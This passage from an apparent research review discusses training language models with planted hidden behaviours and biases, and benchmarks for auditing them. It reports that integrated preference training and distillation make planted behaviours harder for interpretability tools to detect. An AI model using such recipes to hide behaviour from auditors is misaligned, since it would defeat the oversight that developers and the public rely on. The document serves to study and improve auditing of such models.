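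They trained each behaviour in seven ways. Integrated DPO, the recipe that produced the weak submarine reading described earlier, includes the planted examples in the model's original preference training. The other six recipes add the behaviour to a finished model through DPO, transcript distillation or synthetic documents, each using either behaviour data alone or behaviour data plus an equal amount of unrelated data.

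Three behaviours, seven recipes and two base models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, make 42 organisms. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake training with the data in a different order, and five teach OLMo the submarine habit from newly generated data, for a total of 61. (Gemma had already finished its training, so the team gave it an extra DPO stage using OLMo's data. "Integrated" is a looser description there.)

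They also trained 96 students by distillation. A teacher, usually one of the organisms, answers prompts, and a student built on the other base model learns to imitate the answers. The student is never trained on the data that gave the teacher its behaviour.

For each behaviour, Szablewski and colleagues tried to train models that expressed it as often as the integrated model did. On OLMo, the rates were 23–31% for the cake beliefs, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, no trained model in the main results showed its behaviour more than 1% of the time. The team also gave an investigator ordinary responses with no tool output. These responses alone revealed the submarine habit in the document-trained models, so the team dropped those models from the main analysis.

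Few benchmarks match expression rates, so an effect of training recipe like the one in *AuditBench* could partly reflect stronger behaviour in some groups. The rates here are matched, but only loosely in places. The original OLMo model already favours Italian food on 3.0% of prompts, so training added about 6 percentage points to the rate in one Italian-food model and 11.5 in another.

Noise floors come from grading models with the judge for a different behaviour, and they differ between methods. For activation oracles the floor was at most 6.4%, mostly because of one prompt about a dystopian future of intelligent machines. Logit-lens readings were often below their floor, and small differences between such readings mean very little.

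### How much the recipe matters

The logit lens shows how irregular the effect of the recipe can be. These are the readings for the OLMo models, from the difference between the trained model and its ancestor, at the best of three layers:

| Recipe | Submarines | Italian food | Cake baking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.0020 |
| DPO, mixed | 0.095 | 0.019 | 0.0003 |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.208 | 0.009 | 0.0007 |
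| Transcripts, mixed | 0.162 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.687 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Documents, mixed | dropped | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Documents, unmixed | dropped | 0.0004 | 0.024 |

The training recipe that gave the strongest reading was different for each behaviour: transcripts for submarines, integrated DPO for Italian food and documents for cake baking. Five recipes have readings for both submarines and Italian food, and their order is nearly reversed between the two (rank correlation rho = −0.9). With only five recipes this could be chance, and the Italian-food readings are low. The highest comes from a layer where Szablewski and colleagues report no Italian-food signal above the noise floor.

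Activation oracles and steering gave more consistent results. Under both methods, the integrated model was essentially the hardest or second hardest to read for every behaviour on both base models. If the recipe made no difference, a given recipe would finish in the bottom two of seven with probability 2/7, or 2/5 for submarines, where only five recipes remain. The probability of this happening in all six comparisons, if they were independent, is about one in a thousand. The comparisons are not fully independent, and ties among low scores would make the result less surprising, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

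The integrated submarine model had a weaker logit-lens reading than the unmixed DPO model, even though it trained on about 7,000 pairs that showed the habit and the unmixed model trained on only 368. Less exposure to the behaviour therefore does not explain why integrated models are harder to read. The integrated run used a quarter of the unmixed run's learning rate and spread its pairs through the full preference dataset, so the model probably learned the habit through many small changes, alongside everything else it was learning.

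Distillation lowered scores even more dramatically. With activation oracles, the investigator identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in students of trained teachers. The average fell for every behaviour on both base models, by between 5 and 55 percentage points. The teacher's own recipe mattered a good deal:

| Teacher trained with | Oracle accuracy on its students |
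|---|---|
| Transcripts | 28.9% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| DPO | 5.6% |

Students, like models trained by transcript distillation, learn by imitating transcripts, and both use the same pool of prompts. The main difference is who wrote the answers. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data has an unnatural style that affects the trained model, while a teacher's answers show the behaviour in the teacher's normal way of writing.

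This is plausible, but their control experiment gives some evidence against it. Some teachers had no special training and showed the behaviour only because they were prompted to. These teachers also wrote in their own style, yet oracles read their students easily. However, some of these students were easy to identify without tools, so the comparison is confounded. Dilution may also contribute, because the team did not remove answers in which the teacher failed to show its behaviour. An Italian-food teacher shows its behaviour in roughly one answer in ten, so its student gets most of its food examples from answers with no Italian bias.

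Some other training choices had effects that were hard to predict. Submarine models trained on newly generated data were harder to read than the originals under every recipe, and the order of the recipes changed. Changing the base model left the order much the same for Italian food but changed it a lot for cake baking. Reordering the training data had little effect. Even in the outlying runs, scores moved much less than they did between recipes, which suggests that the recipe effects aren't just accidents of a single training run.

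### Why the two studies disagree about mixing

The clearest conflict with Minder and colleagues concerns the effect of mixing unrelated data into training. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare eight pairs of OLMo models, with one model in each pair trained on mixed data. Mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two pairs, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. They used one unrelated example for every example of the behaviour, ten times the proportion that had sharply reduced the traces in the earlier experiments.

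Part of the explanation is probably what each team held constant. Minder and colleagues fixed the number of documents about the false facts, and the strength of the belief sometimes fell. Szablewski and colleagues instead varied the amount of training to reach a similar expression rate. Their mixed DPO cake model trained on about 6,750 pairs with false facts, compared with 2,700 for the unmixed one. The extra training could restore whatever trace the mixing had removed. It cannot be the full explanation, though, because in several other pairs of models the mixed model saw fewer examples of the behaviour than the unmixed one.

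The earlier experiments also used different methods, Patchscope and steering, and almost all were on document-trained models. When Szablewski and colleagues used the logit lens, which is closer to Patchscope than an oracle is, mixed models did tend to be somewhat harder to read. Their unrelated data may also have been less varied than they intended, because about 36% of the source dataset was duplicates.

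Mixing seems to weaken the constant shift that simple methods pick up, at least in document-trained models. But a benchmark developer can't assume that a mixed organism is a harder test for every tool, particularly after training it longer to restore the behaviour to full strength.

### From recipes to methods

None of this yet shows that a ranking of methods would change, because the order stays the same if a recipe makes models equally harder to read for every method. The most consistent results in *The Model Organism Lottery* largely fit this pattern. Distilled students were harder to read with oracles, and the trends were similar for steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens that has to be fitted to a model on ordinary text first. A benchmark of distilled students might give every method a lower score and still rank them exactly as before. (If scores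 fall close to zero, of course, there may be no reliable ranking left.)

Changing the training recipe changes the ranking of methods only if it affects their scores differently and the difference is large enough to overcome any overall advantage that one method has.

Suppose an investigator uses either an activation oracle or steering on models trained with two different recipes, and the score is always the percentage of runs in which the investigator names the behaviour. The table gives two invented cases, and steering's scores are the same in both.

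| | Transcripts | Integrated DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, case A | 80% | 50% |
| Oracle, case B | 45% | 15% |
| Steering, both cases | 20% | 30% |

In both cases, the oracle scores higher on the transcript-trained model than on the integrated one, while steering does the reverse, so which training recipe is easier depends on the method. In case A, the oracle outscores steering by 60 points on the transcript-trained model and by 20 on the integrated one, so the ranking of methods carries over. In case B, the oracle outscores steering by 25 points on the transcript-trained model but trails it by 15 on the integrated one, so the ranking of methods reverses.

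The interaction is the same size in both cases. Changing from transcripts to integrated DPO lowers the oracle's score by 30 points and raises steering's by 10, a difference of 40. The cases differ only in that the oracle's scores are 35 points lower throughout case B, so knowing how each method's scores change between recipes is not enough to tell the cases apart.

Szablewski and colleagues are mostly in this position, because they score their methods on different scales. Their data can still reveal interaction. If one method scores higher on recipe X than on recipe Y and another does the reverse, stretching or shifting the scales won't remove the disagreement. For example, on Italian food the integrated model ranks first under the logit lens but at or near the bottom under oracles and steering. This example is weak, however, because it relies on the same low logit-lens reading as before.

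Using activation oracles in two ways gives a firmer comparison, because both sets of scores are on the same scale. Oracles that read only the trained model's activations did about equally well on all the Italian-food models. Oracles that read the difference from an earlier model's activations did very well on some training recipes and poorly on others, so the benefit of having the earlier model depended heavily on the recipe. Reading the difference still did better wherever its results were above the noise floor, so the order of the two methods appears to have held. This resembles case A more than case B.

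Extending this to more methods would not take much work. In both the oracle and steering experiments, an investigator that does not know the answer writes down a guess at the behaviour, so one judge could mark all the guesses right or wrong. Because the models and code are public, another group could do this without training anything new. The result would be a table like the one above, with real numbers.

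### Are single-recipe organisms weak proxies?

Szablewski and colleagues conclude that organisms made with a single recipe are "weak proxies for interpretability progress". This is more convincing for absolute scores than for improvements between versions of a tool. Suppose a developer reports that a new oracle identifies the planted behaviour in 60% of transcript-trained models, up from 40% for the previous version. The results give good reason to doubt that the new oracle would reach 60% on models trained another way, since oracle accuracy varied widely between recipes even at similar expression rates. The experiments do not show whether it would still beat the old oracle, because they did not compare successive versions of a tool.

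The evidence for the recipe effects also has limits. Both base models have only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the planted behaviours are harmless. A model of this size probably could not manage sophisticated deception, and a larger one might represent deception quite differently from a harmless preference such as a fondness for submarines. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but this does not show that integrated training or distillation would hide a behaviour equally well at that scale.

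Szablewski and colleagues reordered the training data only for the cake models, and integrated DPO covers just one stage of training. They expect behaviours that a model learns earlier, for instance during pretraining, to be even harder to detect. That seems reasonable, though they did not test it.

Models with equal expression rates can also differ in other ways. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reanalysed 19 of the Lottery organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original model in general ability. Some of the apparent effect of the recipe could therefore be due to general ability lost in training.

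Despite these limits, Szablewski and colleagues sensibly recommend testing each method on organisms from many recipes and base models, matching and reporting expression rates, and including students of DPO-trained teachers as difficult cases that take little compute to produce. Training an integrated model took about four hours on four high-end processors, while ordinary fine-tuning took about half an hour on one. The students of DPO-trained teachers were at least as hard to interpret as the integrated models.

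However, a model organism that is harder to interpret is not necessarily more realistic. There is a fairly direct argument that integrated training is realistic, because it copies a stage of how developers actually train models. A distilled student might be hard to interpret because its behaviour resembles one that arose naturally, or just because it lacks the artefacts that current tools exploit. A tool tuned to do well on such students could end up exploiting some artefact of distillation instead.

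## The case for checking organisms before using them as tests

Researchers who train a model organism the way developers train ordinary models can't be sure what mechanism it has learned, so they lack a full answer to check a method against. They can instead force it to use a mechanism they choose, which gives them the answer, but then they can't be sure that any model would come to work that way in practice. Either problem is a reason to put less trust in a method's high score.

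Most of the organisms described so far are a compromise. Their builders know which behaviour they planted but not how the network produces it, and the training is only partly realistic.

One response is to check each organism for damage before testing methods on it. Narrow training can make a model worse at other tasks, and the damage may differ between organisms. A method could then fail on an organism for reasons that would never arise in a real audit, which would be one cause of disagreement between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues make this argument in detail and think that organisms that pass such checks would support broader conclusions.

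### Signs of damage

In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported tests of three published collections of organisms, including *AuditBench*. Most of the organisms did nearly as well as their original models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But they followed instructions less well and had less coherent preferences.

Some document-trained organisms also repeated material from their training data. The team collected 18,584 completions from *AuditBench* models based on Qwen 3 14B without telling the models that they were PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the completions mentioned PRISM-4 or the fictional laboratory that created it. When asked what had inspired a book's author, a model trained to flatter users credited PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise.

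Leaks like this could distort a comparison of tools. Scaffolded text completion, for example, should do especially well on a model that recites documents about its own secret. In a comment on the post, another team reported that a tool designed to find such recitations had beaten every other tool on *AuditBench*, with an average detection rate of 73%. A real model with a hidden aim would probably have no such documents to recite.

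The evidence of actual damage is weaker. One of *AuditBench*'s developers replied that the main results came from Llama models and that the team had trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains why one of them often garbled its reasoning. Another commenter pointed out that MMLU scores fell noticeably only in models with personas such as a poet or a flatterer, which nobody would expect to answer exam questions normally. On this view, most of the organisms are still competent assistants, but their planted behaviours are too conspicuous, which is a different problem for an auditing benchmark.

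### What Wang and colleagues check

The checks compare an organism with its base model, the model as it was before anyone planted the behaviour. They first measure how often the behaviour appears. Let r be the expression rate on prompts containing the trigger, and r_c the rate on matching prompts without it. A good organism has a high r and a low r_c. A model that recommends low doses for every patient, for example, has a high r_c, so it has not learned a bias about Asian patients.

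Four further scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means indistinguishable from the base model:

- Knowledge is the organism's MMLU accuracy divided by the base model's, with a maximum of 1.
- Chat quality is the same ratio for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to open-ended questions.
- For natural reasoning, a language model studies worked maths answers from both models and then guesses which model wrote a new one. If it is right a fraction d of the time, the score is 2(1 − d), again with a maximum of 1. Chance performance gives 1, and 75% accuracy gives 0.5.
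- For natural activations, Patchscope turns the average activation difference into words, as in the work on narrow fine-tuning, and the score is the share of words unrelated to the planted behaviour.

For a specialised organism, accuracy in its own field can be a fifth score. Wang and colleagues reviewed eleven earlier works on organisms and found that all measured the behaviour but none fully measured chat quality.

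The activation score is the result of an interpretability method. If a benchmark includes only organisms with high activation scores, it includes only those on which that method fails, so the method is almost certain to rank near the bottom. It would be fairer to report the score than to select organisms by it.

### Merging an organism with its base model

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they advise against mixing in chat data by default. They also propose a simple repair, which is to average the organism's weights with those of its base model:

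W = (1 − q)W_base + qW_target

W_target is the model after training on the behaviour. At q = 1 the result is that model, and at q = 0 it is the base model. The formula is equivalent to W_base + q(W_target − W_base), so a merged model keeps a fraction q of every change that training made. Lowering q brings back knowledge, chat quality and natural reasoning but risks losing the behaviour.

The idea comes from constrained optimisation. The aim here would be to make the behaviour as strong as possible while keeping every other score above a minimum. The base model meets every minimum but lacks the behaviour, while the target model has the behaviour but may miss some minimums. Merging searches for a good compromise on the line between the two models.

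This can work because the behaviour and the damage fade at different rates. In one model with a bias about patients' age, the behaviour rate was 0.72 at q = 1 and no lower at q = 0.8. It fell below the required 0.60 only when q was 0.6 or less. As q fell, accuracy on medical questions rose from 82% of the base model's level to 97%, though some of that gain may have come after the behaviour had faded. Average gains were small. Merged models had a mean of 0.970 across the five scores for the age bias and 0.983 for a gender bias, compared with 0.958 and 0.980 for ordinary DPO models.

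Merging also leaves some traces intact, because it multiplies every singular value of the weight difference by q without changing the singular vectors. The stable rank therefore stays the same, and SVD rank truncation would keep a smaller version of the same component it keeps from the original organism.

### Retraining 80 Pando models

Pando is a collection of small models that each follow a hidden rule to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues took 80 of these models, all made with SFT, and used DPO to train a new model on each rule. The new models followed the rules about as accurately as the originals. Their chat quality averaged about 94% of the base model's level, compared with 86% for the originals, and they scored about 0.88 for natural reasoning, compared with 0.47.

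They then tested nine tools on both versions. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions along with a tool's output and wrote down the rule it inferred. Its score was how accurately that rule predicted 90 other decisions. For each tool, they fitted the regression

Δaccuracy = a_depth + β₁ΔMMLU + β₂ΔMT-Bench + β₃Δreasoning + β₄Δactivations + error

where Δ is the change from the original model to the retrained one, and a_depth allows the average change to differ with the depth of the rule's decision tree. For the logit lens, the four validation scores explained an extra 25% of the variance (an added R² of 0.25). Four unrelated predictors would be expected to add about 5% by chance. Gains in MMLU and MT-Bench both went with better recovery of the rule, each with a standardised coefficient of 0.34.

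One of the rules, for example, depended heavily on the car's brand, and the answer for a BMW was usually no. In six such cases, "BMW" appeared among the logit lens's ten most likely words 13 times across the layers of the original model and 64 times across the layers of the retrained one. The agent's rule mentioned the brand in one of five runs with the original model and in four of five with the retrained one.

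For most of the other tools, the link was weak or absent. After correction for multiple tests, the only other tool with a significant association was circuit tracing, which maps how internal features influence an answer, and leaving out a single model could make that association disappear. For relevance patching, which estimates how much each detail of the car affects the decision, better chat quality went with worse recovery (a coefficient of −0.31), but the tool's overall association was not significant after correction. If the difference in sign is real, though, repairing organisms would change the ranking of the tools as well as their scores.

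Comparing changes within each rule was sensible because simpler comparisons between models were misleading. Among the original 80 models, those with better MMLU and MT-Bench scores seemed easier to interpret with nearly every tool, apparently because their rules were simpler. Simple rules are easier to guess, and training a model to follow them does less damage. The pattern held even when the agent saw only the ten decisions and had no other access to the model, so the model's chat quality could not have helped. When Wang and colleagues controlled for rule complexity, the correlations fell to near zero.

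Looking at changes removes only part of this problem, though they argue that it removes all of it because the rule is the same before and after. Subtraction removes a constant effect of the rule, but the rule's complexity may also affect how much a model can change. A complex rule does more damage for retraining to undo and leaves the agent more room to improve. The regression controls for depth, but some deep trees reduce to very simple rules, so adding complexity to the regression would be an easy check.

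### Nineteen Lottery models

The association is larger in the Lottery collection but less convincing. Wang and colleagues checked 19 of its OLMo models and reran the logit lens and activation oracles. They first subtracted the average for each planted behaviour, so that differences between behaviours could not produce a correlation. Logit-lens readings then had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, 0.61 with MT-Bench and 0.58 with natural reasoning. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.39 to 0.92 for MMLU and from 0.13 to 0.85 for MT-Bench.

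These correlations held only when the lens read the trained model alone. When it read the difference from an earlier model (diffing), the correlations with MMLU and MT-Bench were 0.16 and 0.01. For oracles, both correlations were slightly negative with or without diffing.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice between DPO and SFT accounts for most of the pattern. After the same adjustment, a randomly chosen DPO model had a 90% chance of scoring higher on MMLU than a randomly chosen SFT model, and a 96% chance of having the higher logit-lens reading. DPO and SFT models also differ in many other ways, so general ability may have nothing to do with the readings.

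The readings are also doubtful. The highest for any submarine model was 0.00087, nearly 800 times smaller than the best reading from a difference between models. Readings from the trained models alone were highest at the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues found none above the noise floor.

These readings are also doubtful because the fragment that the judge most often counted as related to submarines, "/sub", looks more like part of a web address. It appeared at 6 to 12 positions in each DPO model and at none in the SFT models. The original OLMo may well produce it too, in which case a model would get a higher reading just for having changed less. Scoring the original model in the same way would show whether this happened.

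### Three clinical biases

Wang and colleagues also built their own organisms by training Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with a bias. The three biases are diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, treating young patients aggressively, and giving Asian patients low doses. A medical model might plausibly pick up such biases in ordinary training.

The training covered only the choice of answer, so any reasoning a model gives later comes from its earlier training. In half of the training cases with the trigger, the biased answer was also medically correct, which helped the models keep their medical accuracy. Of 603 candidate models, 163 learned their bias reliably enough to use.

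DPO models kept about 10 to 17 percentage points more of the base model's medical accuracy than SFT models did. Mixing in chat data made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models picked up the style of the chats. One chat dataset raised the share of maths answers with bullet points from 1.5% to 11.1%. Researchers usually mix in chat data to remove traces from activations, but the unmixed models already scored at least 0.989 on the measure used to check for them.

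An auditing agent based on Gemma 4 31B then tried to identify each bias. It saw ten of the model's answers, had up to 15 turns to investigate, and received a grade from 1 to 5 for its conclusion. The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. This matches how often the models openly reasoned from the patient's group, which was 79% of the time for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age.

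How much the white-box tools helped also depended on the bias. Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and an SAE all helped with race, but honesty steering lowered the average grade on the age bias by 0.21. In one audit, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, and the agent spent a whole run investigating a supposed link between lithium and bipolar disorder without ever testing the patient's age.

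Honesty steering therefore ranked above using no tool for one bias and below it for another. The difference is small and involves only two configurations, but it changes the order of the methods. It also occurred among models that were mostly close to their base model, with mean validation scores above 0.9 for most recipes, so good validation scores evidently don't prevent such reversals.

The scores also did not consistently predict how easy a bias was to find. Among models with the race bias, those with better medical accuracy tended to show more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (a rank correlation of 0.49). Among models with the gender and age biases, those with better chat quality tended to show fewer relevant words (−0.40 and −0.49). For the agent's grades, only one of 60 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it was negative. Wang and colleagues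 conclude that validation scores predict what a tool will reveal, but an auditor facing a new bias would not know whether a higher score meant the bias would be easier or harder to find.

### Are realistic organisms easier or harder to read?

These results seem to conflict with the original Lottery findings. Szablewski and colleagues found that their most realistic training often made behaviours harder to read, while Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the base model were easier to read with the logit lens.

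Diffing could explain much of this. The main Lottery results come from comparing a trained model with an ancestor. Crude training may leave a large difference between the two, which helps a diffing tool even if the training damaged the model. A tool that reads only the trained model can't use that difference, and it may work better when the model's normal workings are intact. The Pando results fit this explanation, since the logit lens read only the trained models. The Lottery readings fit it too, but they are too close to noise to add much.

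The two groups also mean different things by "realistic". Arcadia Alignment distinguishes training realism (whether the behaviour could arise in a plausible development process) from realism of behaviour (whether the resulting model acts like one a developer might release). Integrated DPO is meant to make training realistic, whereas the validation scores mostly measure how the finished model behaves.

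A model can pass the behavioural checks even after very unrealistic training. The submarine model made with unmixed DPO was trained only on submarine pairs, yet it stayed close to its base model on all four scores, as did the integrated model. Both would pass, although the logit-lens reading with diffing was six times as high for the unmixed model as for the integrated one.

The activation check can also pass an organism that is very easy to read with a different diffing method. The submarine model with the strongest logit-lens reading scored about 0.97 for natural activations. This can happen because the check measures the middle layer on ordinary web text, whereas the logit-lens reading came from the last layer on chat data.

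Francis Rhys Ward's *three types of model organism* (2026) holds that constructed organisms should behave like the real case but need not be difficult tests for safety measures. An easy organism may be realistic if the real behaviour would also be easy to find. Someone who wants to know how a tool performs in the worst case should deliberately choose difficult organisms, which a validation score won't identify.

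### The missing comparison

No study has tested whether method rankings agree better across validated organisms. The correlations from the Pando and Lottery models relate a model's condition to one tool's success at a time, and they can't show that damage caused the tool to fail. Even if damage did cause the failure, repairing it would improve ranking transfer only if it reduced the interaction between method and benchmark.

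A direct test would score the same tools on damaged and repaired versions of two collections of organisms. If validation helps, the rankings from the two collections should agree more closely for the repaired versions. Wang and colleagues already have both versions of one collection, in their original and retrained Pando models. But with nine tools, only a large improvement in agreement could be distinguished from chance.

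Researchers could use merging to test whether damage itself makes tools fail. They could vary q over a range where the behaviour stays equally strong but the validation scores change, and run each tool at each value. The test would be clearest for tools that examine only the trained model, because merging also shrinks the difference from the base model. That smaller difference alone might make a diffing tool do worse on a healthier organism.

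## The case for testing on behaviour that nobody planted

Repairing a model organism can make it more like an ordinary model, but a researcher still chose its behaviour and trained it in. Auditors mostly want to find behaviour that nobody intended. This suggests a stricter standard, under which success at finding planted behaviour counts as progress only if it predicts success at finding behaviour that arises on its own.

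Unplanted behaviour has no known cause to check an explanation against. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead change one thing in a prompt, run the model again and measure whether the behaviour still occurs. This gives a definite answer about the effect of that change, even if the rest of the cause remains unclear.

### Explanations as predictions

This approach is based on counterfactual simulatability, the extent to which an explanation of a model's behaviour helps someone predict what the model would do with a different input. Suppose a model misdescribes some code, and an engineer suggests that the names in the code caused the mistake. If the engineer is right, changing the names should prevent it. An explanation that supports no such predictions is of little use, even if it sounds plausible.

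The score that matters is again uplift, because people can often predict a model fairly well without any explanation. If x is the original prompt, y the response, x′ the changed prompt and e the explanation or tool output, then

uplift = score of a predictor who sees (x, y, x′, e) − score of a predictor who sees (x, y, x′)

This standard is modest because it covers only edits to a single prompt, whereas Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding covers arbitrary inputs.

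### The four steps of CHIVE

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that automates the approach. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a target model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A language model then reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, and this question stays fixed so that rates are comparable.

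One conversation contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 5, its results run from 5 to 14. Gemma 3 27B traced these steps correctly but then, in 26 of 30 responses, described the results as lying between min and max.

In the third step, an agent edits the prompt to find out what drives the behaviour and collects 30 new responses to each version. These are some of its results for randomNum:

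| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3% |
| Rename only max | 17% |
| Rename only min | 7% |
| Rename them to upper and lower | 57% |
| Add a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| Show the function without the surrounding code | 93% |

The error nearly disappears with neutral names (1 response in 30) and partly returns with other names that suggest a range. The pair of names apparently influences the model's answer more than the calculation it has just done.

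Finally, a language model grades how well the experiments support the proposed explanation, and CHIVE keeps only investigations with high grades. Karvonen and colleagues still don't assume the explanations are true, because a language model wrote them and some are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so the benchmark relies only on the measured effects of the edits.

Each investigation supplies up to four claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Claims in between are left out because, with 30 responses per version, the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points. Renaming both parameters in randomNum changed the rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true.

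Three filters then remove claims with vague causes, edits whose effect did not recur when an agent repeated them, and edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma, filtering and balancing reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The filters favour behaviour with a single clear cause, which may not represent odd behaviour in general, but the main result was the same without them.

### Natural-language autoencoders

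One of the tools in the comparison was a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a method from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to produce the original activation, with a result ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

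FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is an average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not reward the text for being true or even readable. To keep it readable, the team first trained both models on short texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 had imagined what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. The text still contains made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby positions were right more often than isolated ones. However, the team could check only claims about the input text,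 so it is unknown whether these patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking.

NLAs have done well on planted behaviour. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an agent investigating the model from the 2025 auditing game, the agent could find the root cause without access to training data. An SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help. SAEs had helped in earlier audits of this model, but those SAEs had been trained on text that included the incriminating documents.

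### No benefit from any tool

Karvonen and colleagues tested an activation oracle, an NLA and an SAE, which they chose because each had helped in earlier auditing games. A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the prompt and response, then estimated the probability that a claim was true. When given one of these tools, it could also make five requests for information about the target's activations.

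The main score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The accuracy figures below are approximate. Those for the tools are calculated from how many answers each tool changed and in which direction.

| Predictor | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 73% |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 1 point lower |
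| With SAE | 0.812 | 2 points lower |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 2 points lower |

With 1,294 claims, the 95% interval extends roughly 0.02 either side of each AUROC and about 2.4 percentage points either side of each accuracy. Comparing predictors on the same claims is more precise, and the 95% interval for each tool's effect on AUROC included zero. The test could have missed a very small benefit, but probably not a large one.

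The result held for a second target, Qwen3-8B, and for predictors from two other model families. GPT-5.5 scored 0.819 without tools and 0.809 to 0.812 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools, falling from 0.793 to 0.746 with the SAE and 0.654 with the NLA. Allowing more requests did not help. Neither did turning on the target's reasoning, even when the comparison covered only claims that the transcript-only predictor was unsure about. This makes it unlikely that the tools failed just because predictions from the transcript alone left no room for improvement.

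These results are of little use for ranking the three tools against one another. The SAE came first and the NLA last with Opus, and the order was reversed with GPT-5.5, but the differences were too small to be meaningful. The change from the auditing games is in how the tools compare with using no tool.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. The NLA changed 16% of answers on true claims and 10% on false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The predictor had become more sceptical of all claims without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

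The tools probably failed because their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected them. In a sample of 479 true claims, a language-model judge found only three (0.6%) for which the NLA text explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour. Searching every position in the transcript, not just those the predictor had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%. Weaker clues were more common, but adding them to the transcript-only predictions improved AUROC by just 0.001. This analysis covered only the NLA, so the other tools may have failed for different reasons.

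Some outputs misled the predictor. One user asked about the goals that Twitch streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a default value it had copied from the description of an unrelated function. The NLA text mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had come up with a well-known name itself and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, the predictor had noticed that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and had leaned towards the right answer.

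### Failed transfer or a different task?

CHIVE differs from auditing games in the task as well as in whether the behaviour was planted, so comparing their results can't show on its own that the tools work on planted behaviour and fail on unplanted behaviour. The investigator in an auditing game has to find something hidden, whereas the investigator in CHIVE already knows the behaviour and a possible cause, and has to decide whether that cause produces the behaviour.

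A model trained to keep a secret word often has that word active just as it begins a reply, although the word appears nowhere in the conversation. An investigator can therefore succeed by looking for concepts that seem out of place. In CHIVE, the cause of the behaviour is normally in the prompt already, so finding it among the activations adds little. Part of this difference comes from narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusual traces, and part comes from what the investigator is asked to find.

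The predictors in CHIVE also had less freedom than most auditing agents, because they could only read activations. They could not talk to the target or edit its prompt, since that would have revealed the answer, and they could not use steering, since that might have nearly revealed it. They therefore could not get an idea from an interpretability tool and then test it in conversation, which is a common way of using these tools. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

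A fairly simple experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could ask the kind of question used in CHIVE about model organisms, for example whether a model trained to mention submarines would still do so if the user asked about a cruise ship instead of a warship. If tools helped there, the planting would explain much of the earlier success. If they did not, the main problem would be that current tools are poor at identifying causes, whether or not the behaviour was planted.

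There is less evidence on the other missing combination, finding an unknown cause of unplanted behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA text referred to the other language long before the reply began. They therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

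That is a success on a fault that nobody planted, but the tool may not have been necessary. When Karvonen and colleagues gave older models only a description of the behaviour, Claude Opus 4.1 included this cause in its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Someone who already knows the cause may write a more helpful description, so the comparison could overstate how well models guess without the tool. Still, the case studies would be more convincing if they had included such a comparison from the start.

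### Tool readings in system cards

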